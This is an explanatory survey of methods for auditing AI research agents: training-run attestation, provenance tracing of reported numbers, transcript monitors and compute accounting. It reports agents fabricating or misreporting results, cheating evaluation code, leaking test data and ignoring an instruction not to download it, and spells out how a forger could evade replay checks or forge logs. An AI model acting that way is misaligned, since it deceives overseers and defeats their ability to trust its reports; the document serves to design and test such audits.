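Liu and Sharma measured the overhead on a language model with 2.02 billion weights, split between two GPUs. With 1% of updates repeated, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more GPU memory. Repeating the updates accounts for a small part of this overhead. In a smaller test, most of the extra time came from copying the optimizer state out of the GPU and writing the record.

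### Why small changes disturb the fingerprint

The attestor multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix and hashes the result, because hashing billions of weights after every update would be slow. The multiplication, called a projection, reduces each row of weights to a few numbers.

A tiny example shows what a projection reveals. Suppose a row has three weights, a, b and c, and the attestor keeps only the number

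(2a + 2b + c) / 3

If a forger raises the weight a by 0.03, the projection rises by 0.02. Changing a single weight always affects the projection, so the forger has to alter at least one other weight to hide the change, for example by lowering b by 0.03.

If the attestor keeps 20 numbers per row, a forger's change to the row must leave all 20 the same to go undetected, which means satisfying 20 equations. Because the projection is random, these equations are almost certainly independent, so the forger has to alter at least 21 weights in the row, by amounts that cancel out exactly.

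This makes accidental or careless changes very easy to detect. However, a determined forger can solve the equations, because the record discloses the projection matrix. Liu and Sharma tested such an attack on a model with 100 million weights. They tried to change its output on chosen texts but not on ordinary text, using only weight changes that should cancel out in the projection. The fingerprint still differed for all the altered models they report, and they had trouble changing the chosen outputs without also affecting the ordinary ones.

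In exact arithmetic, changes that cancel out would leave no difference, so rounding probably made these detectable. A verifier that has to allow for larger rounding differences might miss them.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Liu and Sharma prove an upper limit on the chance that a record with false updates passes. The theorem depends on several assumptions besides secure hashes and signatures:

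- The projection uses exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round.
- The prover cannot predict or influence which updates the attestor repeats.
- Each run gets one attempt, and an abandoned run counts as a failure.
- The attestor ensures that every update starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

The rule about abandoned runs matters for small experiments. If a false record has a 5% chance of passing, an agent that could restart freely would need about 20 attempts on average to get one accepted, which would take only about two hours with six-minute runs.

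The theorem gives little protection if a forger chooses changes to the weights that cancel out, so that the fingerprints still match. Repeating an update then reveals the fraud only if the one weight that the attestor compares was altered. If the forger alters 21 of 2.02 billion weights, the chance of comparing one of them is about 1 in 100 million. The attestor repeats only 1% of updates, so the overall chance is about 1 in 10 billion. If the forger alters half the weights, half of the repeated updates will expose the fraud. The evidence that smaller hidden changes do little harm comes only from the experiments.

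The theorem also takes the starting weights as given. An agent could train a model on test questions first and then start the recorded run from the resulting weights. To prevent this, the verifier has to inspect the starting weights or generate them from a seed.

### What repeating 1% of updates can catch

The fingerprints show whether someone changed the weights between two updates, but not whether an update is correct. If an agent secretly adds a test example to a batch, the record remains continuous, and the attestor finds the difference only if it repeats that update.

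If each update has a 1% chance of being repeated, the probability that n false updates all go undetected is 0.99^n, so a 95% chance of detecting at least one requires at least 299 false updates. Repeating 10% of updates would lower that number to 29 but would add to the computation needed for training.

Run 137 has 10,000 steps, so 299 updates are about 3% of it. An agent that invented the last 8,000 steps would have practically no chance of escaping detection. One that faked a stretch of 100 steps would escape 37% of the time, and one that secretly trained on one test image in each of the 26 epochs would escape 77% of the time.

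Liu and Sharma report almost always detecting undeclared data when there was enough of it to plant a backdoor. In those tests, they spread the changes evenly over the run. A forger who put all the changes into three updates would face only about a 3% chance of detection.

### Can the prover forge the sealed program?

The soundness theorem assumes that the attestor works as intended. Liu and Sharma describe two ways to ensure this. One is a cryptographic proof that the attestor ran correctly, which would make the attestor much slower. The other, used in the version they built, is obfuscation, which puts the attestor and its secret keys inside a program whose code is deliberately hard to understand.

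Liu and Sharma assume that the prover controls the training script, memory and storage, but cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. That is a strong assumption, because the program runs on the prover's machine. As with protected hardware, anyone who extracted the main signing key could certify runs that never happened.

The attestor also shares a Python interpreter with the training code, so an agent could try to replace functions the attestor uses. To prevent this, the software repeatedly compares those functions with stored fingerprints and rejects certain risky operations. Liu and Sharma describe this protection as "best-effort".

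Liu and Sharma also gave the finished software to Kimi K3, an AI model working as a coding agent, and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a full security audit. The failed attempt shows that forging a record is not trivial, but it is weak evidence of what a stronger model or a skilled human could do with more time.

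An auditor can avoid depending on obfuscation by running the attestor where the agent cannot access it, either on protected hardware or under a separate account on a machine the auditor controls. The verifier would then have to trust the hardware manufacturer or the machine's owner.

### Who pays, and what the verifier has to trust

The schemes divide the work differently between prover and verifier, and each relies on different assumptions.

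| Scheme | Extra work for the prover | Work for the verifier | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization tests (Choi and colleagues) | Save checkpoints and use a fixed data order | About 1.3% of the training computation, plus any retrained segments | The log lists all the data that matter |
| SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | Record statistics and commit to checkpoints | 1.5 to 2.3 training runs | The prover cannot predict the draws, and false segments exceed the tolerance |
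| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | Record statistics and commit to checkpoints | Repeat the selected steps and any steps leading up to them | The prover cannot predict the draws, and the verifier can reproduce the steps exactly |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Commit to checkpoints and pay a deposit | A committee repeats the selected intervals | Most of the committee is honest |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Read and check the record, without training | Nobody can forge the sealed program |

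Donaghy and colleagues use exactly repeatable training, which is slow for the prover, but many volunteers can each check a few steps on their own computers.

A reviewer who receives hundreds of papers cannot train a reference model for each, so a record that leaves the computation to the prover is attractive. But the reviewer usually does not control the machine that runs the sealed program, and has to trust the obfuscation.

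A laboratory that audits its own agents must do the computation for both the training and the audit. For run 137, repeating 25 of the 100 segments would add 25% to the computation. Training Witnesses would add up to 19% if its overhead were the same for such a small model, which Liu and Sharma did not test. These figures are close, so the choice depends more on what the laboratory wants to detect. Repeating 25 segments would have a 95% chance of exposing a run that is 10% fabricated. The 1% replay would miss the same 1,000 false steps less than once in 20,000 runs, because it selects individual steps from the whole run instead of a few long segments.

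## 2026: checking an agent's files, logs and reported numbers

Repeating part of a training run requires checkpoints, which an agent may not have saved. Auditors often get only a finished report and a folder of code, logs and result files. They can still check a good deal without training anything, and the simplest checks take seconds.

### Files, timestamps and run lengths

An auditor can start by counting files. A report of 200 training runs should come with 200 logs and 200 sets of results. The auditor should take the list of expected runs from the original plan. Claude Fable 5 missed four planned experiments because it took the list from its launch script instead.

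The auditor can then count the epochs or steps in each log and compare them with the report. The auditor can also use the timestamps to check the training speed. Run 137 has 10,000 steps and takes six minutes, or 36 milliseconds per step. Timing 100 steps on the same type of GPU, which takes about four seconds, can confirm this speed. If the timestamps for all 10,000 steps fall within 70 seconds, the agent either trained for fewer steps or used much faster hardware. File dates also limit how much work the agent could have done. An agent that fitted 20 hours of training into three must have had at least seven GPUs.

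These checks mostly catch forgotten or unfinished work. An agent forging a log can write any timestamps in it, and it can change a file's date with a single command.

### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

If an auditor checks the reported accuracy of 91.2% by searching all the result files for 0.912, a match may be a coincidence or belong to another run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepted 87 to 95% of the numbers that their annotators had judged unsupported. The auditor needs the number's provenance, meaning the recorded steps that link it to the run that produced it.

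Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks for this chain. One of the papers they examined gave a value of 0.8749 bits for a quantity called half-chain entropy. The program checked it in four steps:

1. It extracted the number and the words around it.
2. It searched the result files for values that round to 0.8749 and found two. It ignored code and written notes, because a number that the agent typed there is no evidence of an experiment.
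3. It compared the words around the number with the label of each matching entry. The better match was 0.87487, with the label "half_chain_entropy_bits".
4. It repeated the search with ten false values close to the real one, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. None of them matched an entry as well, so the program certified the number.

The score in the third step depends on how many words the claim and the entry share:

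score = shared words / √(all distinct words × words around the claim)

If there are nine words around the claim and four in the entry, with three in common, there are ten distinct words and the score is 3/√90, or about 0.32. The program requires at least 0.12, and the entropy entry scored 0.38. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

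Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, the annotators had traced 78 to the right source. But the program certified only about a third of the numbers with a proper source, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of an error. In two samples, the annotators could trace 57% and 72% of the numbers that the program did not certify.

Given the same evidence, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 accepted more of the properly sourced numbers than the program did (95%), but also more of the unsupported ones (19 of 53, compared with seven). Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were properly sourced. An auditor could therefore use the program to certify what it can, and a language model to decide which of the remaining numbers a person should check first.

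Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the program on 99 agent-written papers. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents. The researchers attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the program had recognized about the same share of properly sourced numbers for Sol as for the other agents. But that share was only about half, and at that rate the program could not have certified 76% of Astra's numbers. Astra's files must have been easier to match, perhaps because Astra labels its results more clearly.

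The program also skips whole numbers, so the auditor still has to count steps and runs in the logs.

### Reading the code behind the number

A number can come from the right run and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a classifier answers only 500 of 1,000 test questions and gets 456 right. Its accuracy over all the questions is 45.6%, but an evaluation script that divides by the number of answers will log 0.912 as "test accuracy". Only someone who reads the script will notice the problem.

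*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes software for automated machine learning research. Its users encountered errors of this kind. Some agents divided scores by quantities taken from the model's own output. Others had a language model write the "correct" answers and then measured agreement with them.

### Evaluating the model again

If the agent hands over its trained models, the auditor can test them directly. Retesting all 200 models takes about 5% of the computation for one training run. The auditor should use a separate evaluation script, since the agent's script may contain the error.

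Repeating an evaluation on the same test set won't reveal that the model trained on the test examples. The auditor needs examples that the agent could not have seen, and a public benchmark may not provide them. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) compared several AI research systems on ProteinGym, a public collection of protein measurements. They had to exclude Kosmos because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

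An auditor who tests on new examples also has to allow for chance. With 1,000 examples in each test set, a score could easily fall from 91.2% to 90% by chance, but not to 80%.

### Running the code on a clean machine

Many results can't be checked by testing a model, so the auditor has to rerun the agent's code. It is best to do this on a new machine, because the code may depend on software or files that exist only on the agent's machine.

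Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, checked the results of 415 small experiments that AI agents had proposed. A second agent wrote and ran the code for each experiment, with a limit of 45 minutes on one GPU. Kanke then deleted the submitted results and reran the evaluation on a machine that this agent had never used. The rerun produced a number for 412 of the 415 experiments.

Rerunning the code shows that it works, but an error in the code will give the same wrong number. Kanke therefore had three AI models judge whether each experiment was valid. A rerun that includes the training also takes as much computation as the original work.

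### How research systems combine the checks

ARIS divides its audit into three stages. By default, the reviewer is a model from a different family than the agent that did the research, because similar models may overlook the same errors.

1. The reviewer reads the evaluation code and the output files. It looks for faulty scores, numbers that match no file, metrics that the code never computes, and conclusions that go beyond what the agent tested.
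2. It marks each claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated. A claim that failed the first stage cannot count as fully supported.
3. A new reviewer, with no memory of the project, compares the numbers in the paper with these verdicts and the raw files. It also checks whether the agent reported only its best random seed.

The reviewers read the files themselves because a summary by the agent might repeat the agent's mistakes. The audit is advisory and does not stop the research. Yang and colleagues describe one overnight project in which the system removed unsupported claims, but they leave a controlled test to future work.

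*OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) makes the checks compulsory. The system captures everything the agent's programs print. Before the agent can finish an experiment, ordinary code confirms that a program ran successfully, that it loaded the real data and that every reported number appears in the captured output. If the agent reports several significance tests, it must also state how many it ran in total.

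In 36 projects, these and similar checks rejected the agent's work 115 times. Most rejections were for missing information or for weak results that the agent presented as findings. Only one was for a number that did not appear in the output. Li and colleagues conclude that outright fabrication is rare, but the check for such numbers is too lenient to establish this. It accepts any number that appears anywhere in the output, so it would miss most misattributed numbers and some invented ones.

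The system also removes most nonsignificant results from the paper and keeps them only in the project's record, as it did with 67 of 332 analyses. The statistical correction still counts these analyses, but someone who reads only the paper will not see them.

DiscoveryAgent saves a copy of the project's code, data and notes after every action. Separate audit agents can search these copies, rerun an analysis or trace a claim to its source. Queen and colleagues tested this by taking 50 claims from a finished project and changing 25 of them to make the results look better. With the project's records, an auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol identified the false claims with an F1 score of 0.965 out of 1. With only the report, it scored 0.268, which is lower than the 0.667 it would have scored by marking all 50 claims as false.

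How the records were organized also mattered. The same auditor did worse on records from Kosmos and from an ordinary coding agent, even though those records contained the evidence. In one case, the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to test it, but the report no longer mentioned this. All three auditors missed the problem because the evidence was spread across separate experiments.

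Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors. The other four also had the saved records and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.5. The groups were very small, and the study does not separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the records.

The audit agent also found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data for ProteinGym despite an instruction not to. The audit agent traced the download to a particular round, and the researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the source and repeated the later work.

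### Monitoring the agent while it works

An audit after a project ends can document an error but not prevent it. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) built one system that audits finished projects and another that intervenes during the work. Both read the agent's transcript, which contains its commands, their output and its written reasoning.

In the review of finished projects, one model reads the transcript section by section. It notes the goals, limits and results, and lists possible violations, quoting the lines that support each one. A second model checks this list and searches for violations that the first one missed. Ordinary code makes sure that the first model reads every section and that the quoted lines exist.

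Siow and colleagues compared the system's findings with real violations that 17 AI researchers had marked in 60 transcripts. The system found 83% of these violations, and 87% of its findings matched one of them. The other 13% were either false alarms or violations that the researchers had overlooked. With a weaker second model, fewer findings were wrong, but the system found only 54% of the violations.

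They then applied it to 300 other projects and found violations in 299, with an average of 13 per project. The violations included misreported results, invented references and inflated claims of novelty, so these figures don't show how often agents faked an experiment.

The live system uses a single model, which warns the agent when it finds a violation. When the agent tries to finish, the system keeps the session open until the model has read the remaining steps. In 60 projects, this reduced the average number of violations at the end from 14.9 to 9.4.

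The true improvement may be smaller, because the same model, GLM-5.3, gave the warnings and helped count the remaining violations. Some of the agent's corrections may have satisfied that model without fully solving the problem. Eight projects had more violations with monitoring than without it. Siow and colleagues examined the 67 violations that remained in these projects and found that the live system had missed 85% of them. Some became apparent only from the complete transcript.

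### What 936 agents found by running the code

The largest test of agents checking one another is a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026). Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed each other's work. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, about 2,000 per study. When agents recalculated the main findings from these files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

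The agents also founded a journal, which produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text of a paper. In a test with 16 flawed papers, they noticed the flaw in 11. But after the authors had corrected the papers and disclosed the limitation, the referees raised the same objection to 10 of them. Because they objected to 69% of the flawed papers and 63% of the corrected ones, their objections told an editor almost nothing about whether a paper was flawed.

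Reading the code worked better. While the referees were unavailable, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to check, another gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Each program could still have produced a number that matched the report.

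After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent withdrew the paper.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. The main conclusion failed for 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, and for 24 of the 120 they had called minor. An editor who relied on the referees' labels would have rejected many sound conclusions and accepted some false ones.

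A correctly computed result can still be misinterpreted. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Tracing the numbers back to the files would not have exposed the mistake, because the errors were real and correctly recorded.

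### How reliable are automated reviewers?

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how often AI reviewers find known errors in economics papers about the effects of policies. Its benchmark, CRED, is based on a list of error types. In papers with a single error, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five out of six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in one year.

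The 99% figure doesn't include false alarms, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured with an earlier model. False alarms matter because most numbers in a report are usually correct. Suppose a report contains 500 numbers, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer finds all 20 but also flags 5% of the correct ones. The auditor then gets 44 warnings, 24 of them false. The reviewers' stated confidence was too unreliable to show when a person should check.

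Errors in real papers are also harder to find than the ones in such tests, for several reasons:

- They often occur together. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that reviewers detected a smaller share when a paper contained more than one. In *Into the Unknown*, the papers that failed the integrity check had an average of about four failures each.
- They may not belong to any type on the list. The 99% applies only to the kinds of error that CRED covers.
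- They may leave no contradiction. Queen and colleagues changed claims in the report and left the correct values in the records, so the auditor could find the error by comparing the two. If an agent uses the wrong formula, the code, the log and the report will all agree on the wrong number.

RIDAR's 83% comes from violations that agents committed on their own, so it is probably a better guide to everyday performance, though it still depends on what the experts noticed.

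### Can the agent forge the evidence?

If an agent can write the files, their consistency doesn't prove that it ran the computation. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program would probably certify an invented accuracy of 0.912 for run 137, because the agent could give the number a label that matches the claim. The forged log could even be easier to trace than an honest agent's untidy files.

A separate system should write the log, which the agent can read but not edit. For example, the agent could submit every job to a queue that the auditor controls. The queue assigns the run number, saves a copy of the script, and records the start time, the GPU's activity and the output. Someone checking the reported 91.2% can then look up run 137 instead of searching for a matching number and guessing where it came from.

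Telling an agent not to change the records protects them less than enforcing the rule with file permissions, because the agent can ignore or misunderstand the instruction, as DiscoveryAgent did with the test data. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that *Station*, another AI research system, gives this kind of instruction, telling the agent that writes the paper not to change the research files.

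*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer and keeps a hash-chained notebook. A program with full access to the notebook can change an old entry and recalculate all the later hashes almost instantly, so the chain protects the record only if someone else holds a copy of a recent hash.

The systems differ in how much of the evidence the agent controls:

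| System | What the auditor relies on | What a dishonest agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| ARIS | Files that the agent points to | Forge the files or leave some out |
| OmniScientist | Program output that the system captures | Write a program that loads the data and prints an invented number |
| DiscoveryAgent | Saved states of the project after every action | Alter them, if it can write to the place where the system stores them |
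| RIDAR | The transcript of the agent's session | Alter it, if it can reach the stored copy |
| Ledger of the 936 agents | Output files and links that the agents kept | Forge an output file and link to it |
| Kanke's clean-machine rerun | A number from a machine the agent never used | Write the answer into the code |

Only Kanke's rerun and OmniScientist's captured output come from outside the agent by design, and the agent still writes the program in both cases. DiscoveryAgent and RIDAR can meet this condition if the operator stores their records where the agent has no write access. After the test data incident, Queen and colleagues isolated DiscoveryAgent's system files more strictly.

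Unlike a protected list of results, a protected transcript also shows how each file was made. If an agent typed the results of run 137 into a file, or wrote a script that prints 0.912 without training anything, the transcript contains the command or script it used. An auditor still has to read the transcript, and in RIDAR's test, the AI reviewers missed about one violation in six even with the full transcript.

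## December 2026: what an audit of many agent-run experiments can guarantee

An auditor with limited computation has to decide what to check. In the running example, an agent reports 200 training runs of 10,000 steps each, or two million steps in 20 hours of GPU time. The best, run 137, scored 91.2%.

### Sampling across the runs

The auditor could pick some of the runs at random and repeat each one in full. Suppose the agent fabricated 10 of the 200. The first run picked is genuine with probability 190/200. If it is, the second is genuine with probability 189/199, and so on. After 51 checks, the product of these probabilities is 4.9%, so the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one fabricated run. The table shows how quickly the number of checks needed grows as the number of fabricated runs falls.

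| Fabricated runs out of 200 | Full repeats for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 51 | 25.5% |
| 5 | 90 | 45% |
| 1 | 190 | 95% |

Checking a small part of every run takes much less computation. If the agent saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and commits to all of them, the auditor can then repeat one randomly chosen segment from each run. For 200 runs, that is 10,000 steps, or half a percent of the total. A wholly fabricated run has no genuine segments, so this check exposes every such run, even if there is only one. The agent has to store about 40,000 checkpoints, or roughly 43 gigabytes for a network of 270,000 weights.

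This guarantee holds only if every forged segment fails when the auditor repeats it. The auditor therefore needs exactly repeatable software or a tolerance that forgers cannot exploit. Honest segments may also fail. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 200 honest runs would produce one failure on average, so the auditor should repeat more segments from a suspicious run before rejecting it.

Checking one random segment per run is less likely to catch partial fabrication than complete fabrication. If the agent stopped a run after 2,000 of its 10,000 steps and invented the rest, the check has an 80% chance of falling in the invented part. If the agent invented a tenth of each of ten runs, all ten checks miss the invented parts about 35% of the time.

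### The run behind the headline

Readers will rely mostly on run 137, but a random sample of 51 runs includes it only about a quarter of the time. Run 137 is also more likely than the others to contain an error that raised its score. Suppose 199 runs score around 88%, and one scores 95% because test examples leaked into its training data. The agent will report that run as its best result. An error that lowers a score by the same amount will probably do little harm, because the affected run will be just one row in a long table.

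The auditor should therefore repeat run 137 from start to finish, which takes another 10,000 steps. Repeating 95% of its segments would leave a 5% chance of missing a single false one and save very little computation. If the report compares run 137 with a baseline, the auditor should repeat the baseline too, because a badly trained baseline makes the new method look better.

Together, these checks take 30,000 steps, or 1.5% of the original computation. That is 18 minutes of GPU time, not counting any slowdown from deterministic software.

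An exact repeat also reproduces any luck in the original, so if run 137 had a favorable random seed, the repeat will too. To learn whether the settings themselves are good, the auditor has to train with new seeds. Five such runs would add 2.5% to the computation.

### Runs missing from the report

If an agent performs 260 runs but reports only 200, no check of those 200, however thorough, can reveal the other 60. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit similarly points out that publishing hashed training records would not prove that a company had trained no other models.

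The auditor has to look at the machines instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks it, for example by repeating some of the work. The data center then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that idle time can be verified too, so that verified work and idle time together account for the chips' full capacity.

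The 200 reported runs should have used 20 hours of GPU time. If the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, recorded 26 hours, the unexplained six hours are enough for 60 more runs. If it recorded 20.5 hours, the extra half hour is enough for only five more full runs, or for 60 that crashed after 30 seconds each. The auditor should count the jobs as well as the hours, and check whether unusually long jobs contain several runs.

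Compute accounting is much less precise in a large data center. A thousand GPUs provide 720,000 GPU-hours in a month. If 1% of that time is unexplained, someone could have used it for 72,000 six-minute single-GPU runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that even sensors outside the chip give no simple way to work out how fast it is computing.

Shavit designed a system for governments that want to detect large training runs that break agreed rules. Software built into each chip would save the model weights in its memory at random times and record their hash. The owner would have to supply a training log that explains each snapshot. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, using a directory of who owns each one. Shavit calculated that for an owner of 1,000 H100 GPUs, inspectors would need to make 243 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run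 as large as GPT-3's. For an owner of 100,000 GPUs, they would need to make about 24,300.

The calculation assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days. A six-minute run would have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of leaving a snapshot, and Shavit says the system does not cover small-scale training. An auditor of small experiments could take snapshots more often. At an average of one per minute, a hidden six-minute run would leave no snapshot only 0.25% of the time, although a run that crashed after 30 seconds would leave none 61% of the time. Any snapshot that matches no reported run would point to an undisclosed run.

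Electrical measurements offer a check that does not depend on the operator's records. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a sensor on a GPU's power supply to detect training that the operator had not declared. The method can fail without warning if the operator corrupts the reference recordings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test a similar idea for whole facilities. Both studies looked for training hidden among other kinds of work, but in a laboratory that openly trains models all day, an undisclosed run would look much like a declared one.

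### If the auditor owns the machines

A laboratory that audits its own agents is in the best position, because it can send every job through a protected queue and keep the records itself.

| Claim | Check | Guarantee | Added computation | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 runs trained a model | Repeat one 50-step segment from each | Exposes every wholly fabricated run | 0.5% | Forged segments fail when repeated |
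| Run 137 followed the reported procedure | Repeat it in full | Exposes any false step that exceeds the tolerance | 0.5% | The tolerance is tight enough |
| Run 137 scored 91.2% | Test the saved model again | Confirms the score on that test set | Almost none | The test labels and evaluation script are correct |
| There were no other runs | Compare the report with the queue and GPU-time records | Limits hidden runs to the unexplained time | Almost none | The agent has no access to other machines |

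The last row often depends on network restrictions. An agent with internet access and a payment method could rent a GPU elsewhere.

### If a trusted cloud provider owns them

When the prover rents its machines, the cloud provider can give the auditor a signed usage record that neither the prover nor its agent can change. The auditor can rent the same type of GPU for the repeats, which allows a tighter tolerance.

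| Claim | Check | Guarantee | Added cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 runs trained a model | Repeat one segment from each on the same type of GPU | Exposes every wholly fabricated run | 0.5% more computation | The prover committed to its checkpoints before the draw, and forged segments fail |
| A particular script produced the 91.2% | Record the run on attested hardware | Ties the number to that script and its data | Somewhat slower training | The chip makers and the recording program |
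| There were no other runs | Compare the report with the signed bill | Limits hidden runs on that account | Almost none | The provider's meter, and the absence of a second account |

### If the prover owns them

The auditor is weakest when the prover controls the hardware. Commitments and repeated segments still work, but the usage records come from the prover.

An outside service can preserve some of the evidence. Keita and Homan built K-Veritas, a program that monitors each run and sends a hash of the record to an independent service for signing. It also registers every run with the service when the run ends, including failed and interrupted ones, so the signed report includes the total. That total omits runs started outside the program. Very short runs also leave little evidence of real work. One published K-Veritas record covers a 1.8-second evaluation, which according to the report produced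 too few hardware readings to judge whether they were consistent with each other.

| Claim | Check | Guarantee | Added cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 runs trained a model | Repeat one random segment from each after the prover commits | Exposes wholly fabricated runs unless the forger can satisfy the tolerance | 0.5% more computation, plus storage | No such forgery method exists for this setup |
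| Run 137 followed the reported procedure | Repeat it in full on the auditor's machine | Exposes false steps that exceed the tolerance | 0.5% more computation | The tolerance allows for two types of GPU without hiding forgeries |
| There were 200 runs | Read the signed count | Covers only runs that the recording program saw | Little | The prover did not alter the operating system or use another machine |
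| The machines did no other work | Measure power or inspect chips | Gives a rough limit, mainly useful for large runs | Sensors and visits | The list of chips is complete and the reference recordings are sound |

Shavit points out that the prover here may be willing to spend more computation on a forgery than the original training took. Proof-of-learning was not designed to stop such a prover.

### How much the best of 200 runs overstates

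Suppose all 200 settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The expected amount by which the best score exceeds the true accuracy is

inflation = σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise that differs from run to run, and κ is the expected maximum of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one per candidate. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), Hu and Tang give κ as about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. For 200 candidates, κ is about 2.75. The table shows the inflation in percentage points for three noise levels.

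| Number of runs | σ = 0.5 points | σ = 1 point | σ = 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 1.77 | 2.65 |
| 200 | 1.37 | 2.75 | 4.12 |
| 260 | 1.42 | 2.83 | 4.25 |

With one point of noise, picking the best of 200 runs makes a true accuracy of 88.4% look like 91.2%, as in the earlier example. Picking from 260 runs instead adds less than a tenth of a point. An auditor can therefore correct for selection with a rough count of the runs, and the compute records are usually good enough for that. The error is far larger if an agent presents the best of 200 runs as its only one. The 60 missing runs can still change the conclusion in another way, for instance if they were repeats of run 137 that scored much worse.

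Finding the right σ is harder. Tests of AI agents can have a larger standard deviation than the one point in the example. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found standard deviations above 1.5 points, even with the models on their least random setting.

Runs that share a test set share some of their luck, because an unusually easy set raises every score. This shared part doesn't affect which run comes first. In *Winning by Peeking* (2026), Zhang and Zhao measured how much their own automated search system had inflated its score by picking its best model on the test set. The inflation was at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a simple formula predicted. To estimate σ for run 137, an auditor can repeat the training with the same settings and several seeds, then measure the spread of the scores on the shared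 test set.

Zhang and Zhao also found that selection on the test set was the smaller of their two problems. After they corrected the comparison, their system's win rate against two competitors fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Selection accounted for 4.8 points of the drop, and unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest. The system had taken a median of 120 seconds despite a 60-second limit, an overrun that would appear in a usage record but not in a results table.

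Score inflation can be much larger when an agent keeps reusing a small test set. Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

Lucky results can also mislead an agent about what to try next. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of earlier agent runs and found that only 16% of the results agents took to be improvements on one benchmark, and 29% on another, truly beat the best so far. Later experiments built on 91% and 52% of these supposed improvements, respectively. An audit that confirms each experiment separately would not show that a line of work began with a lucky score.

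### Plans registered before the runs

A registered plan shows which choices the agent made before it saw any results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies that use AI models in place of human participants. Researchers would register the exact models, prompts, measures and statistical tests, along with the number of versions they had already tried. To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested one psychological effect in 2,430 versions of an experiment and found that it was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative depending on the version.

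For the 200 runs, the plan would list the settings, the seeds, the test set and the rule for choosing a winner. The queue could then link each job to a line in the plan. The agent could still try other things, as long as the report labels them exploratory. Vaccaro also allows plans with several stages if the researchers state the decision rules in advance. For example, an agent could register that after 50 runs it will drop any learning rate at which training became unstable.

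Vaccaro argues, against some researchers, that registration is still useful when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, because cheap experiments make it easy to try many versions and report one. A better objection to registration is that someone can run all the experiments first and register the winner afterward. The template asks about earlier trials, but a dishonest researcher can lie. The queue's timestamps can prove whether registration came first only if the experiments ran on the auditor's machines rather than the prover's.

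A plan also does not show whether run 137 produced the 91.2%. Keita and Homan therefore treat registration as a supplement to signed run records, not a substitute for them.

### A test set the agent never sees

The auditor can keep another 1,000 labeled examples where the agent cannot reach them. After the agent chooses its final model and commits to the weights, the auditor tests the model once on these examples. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) calls this approach "certify-after-search" because the agent can search freely before the final test.

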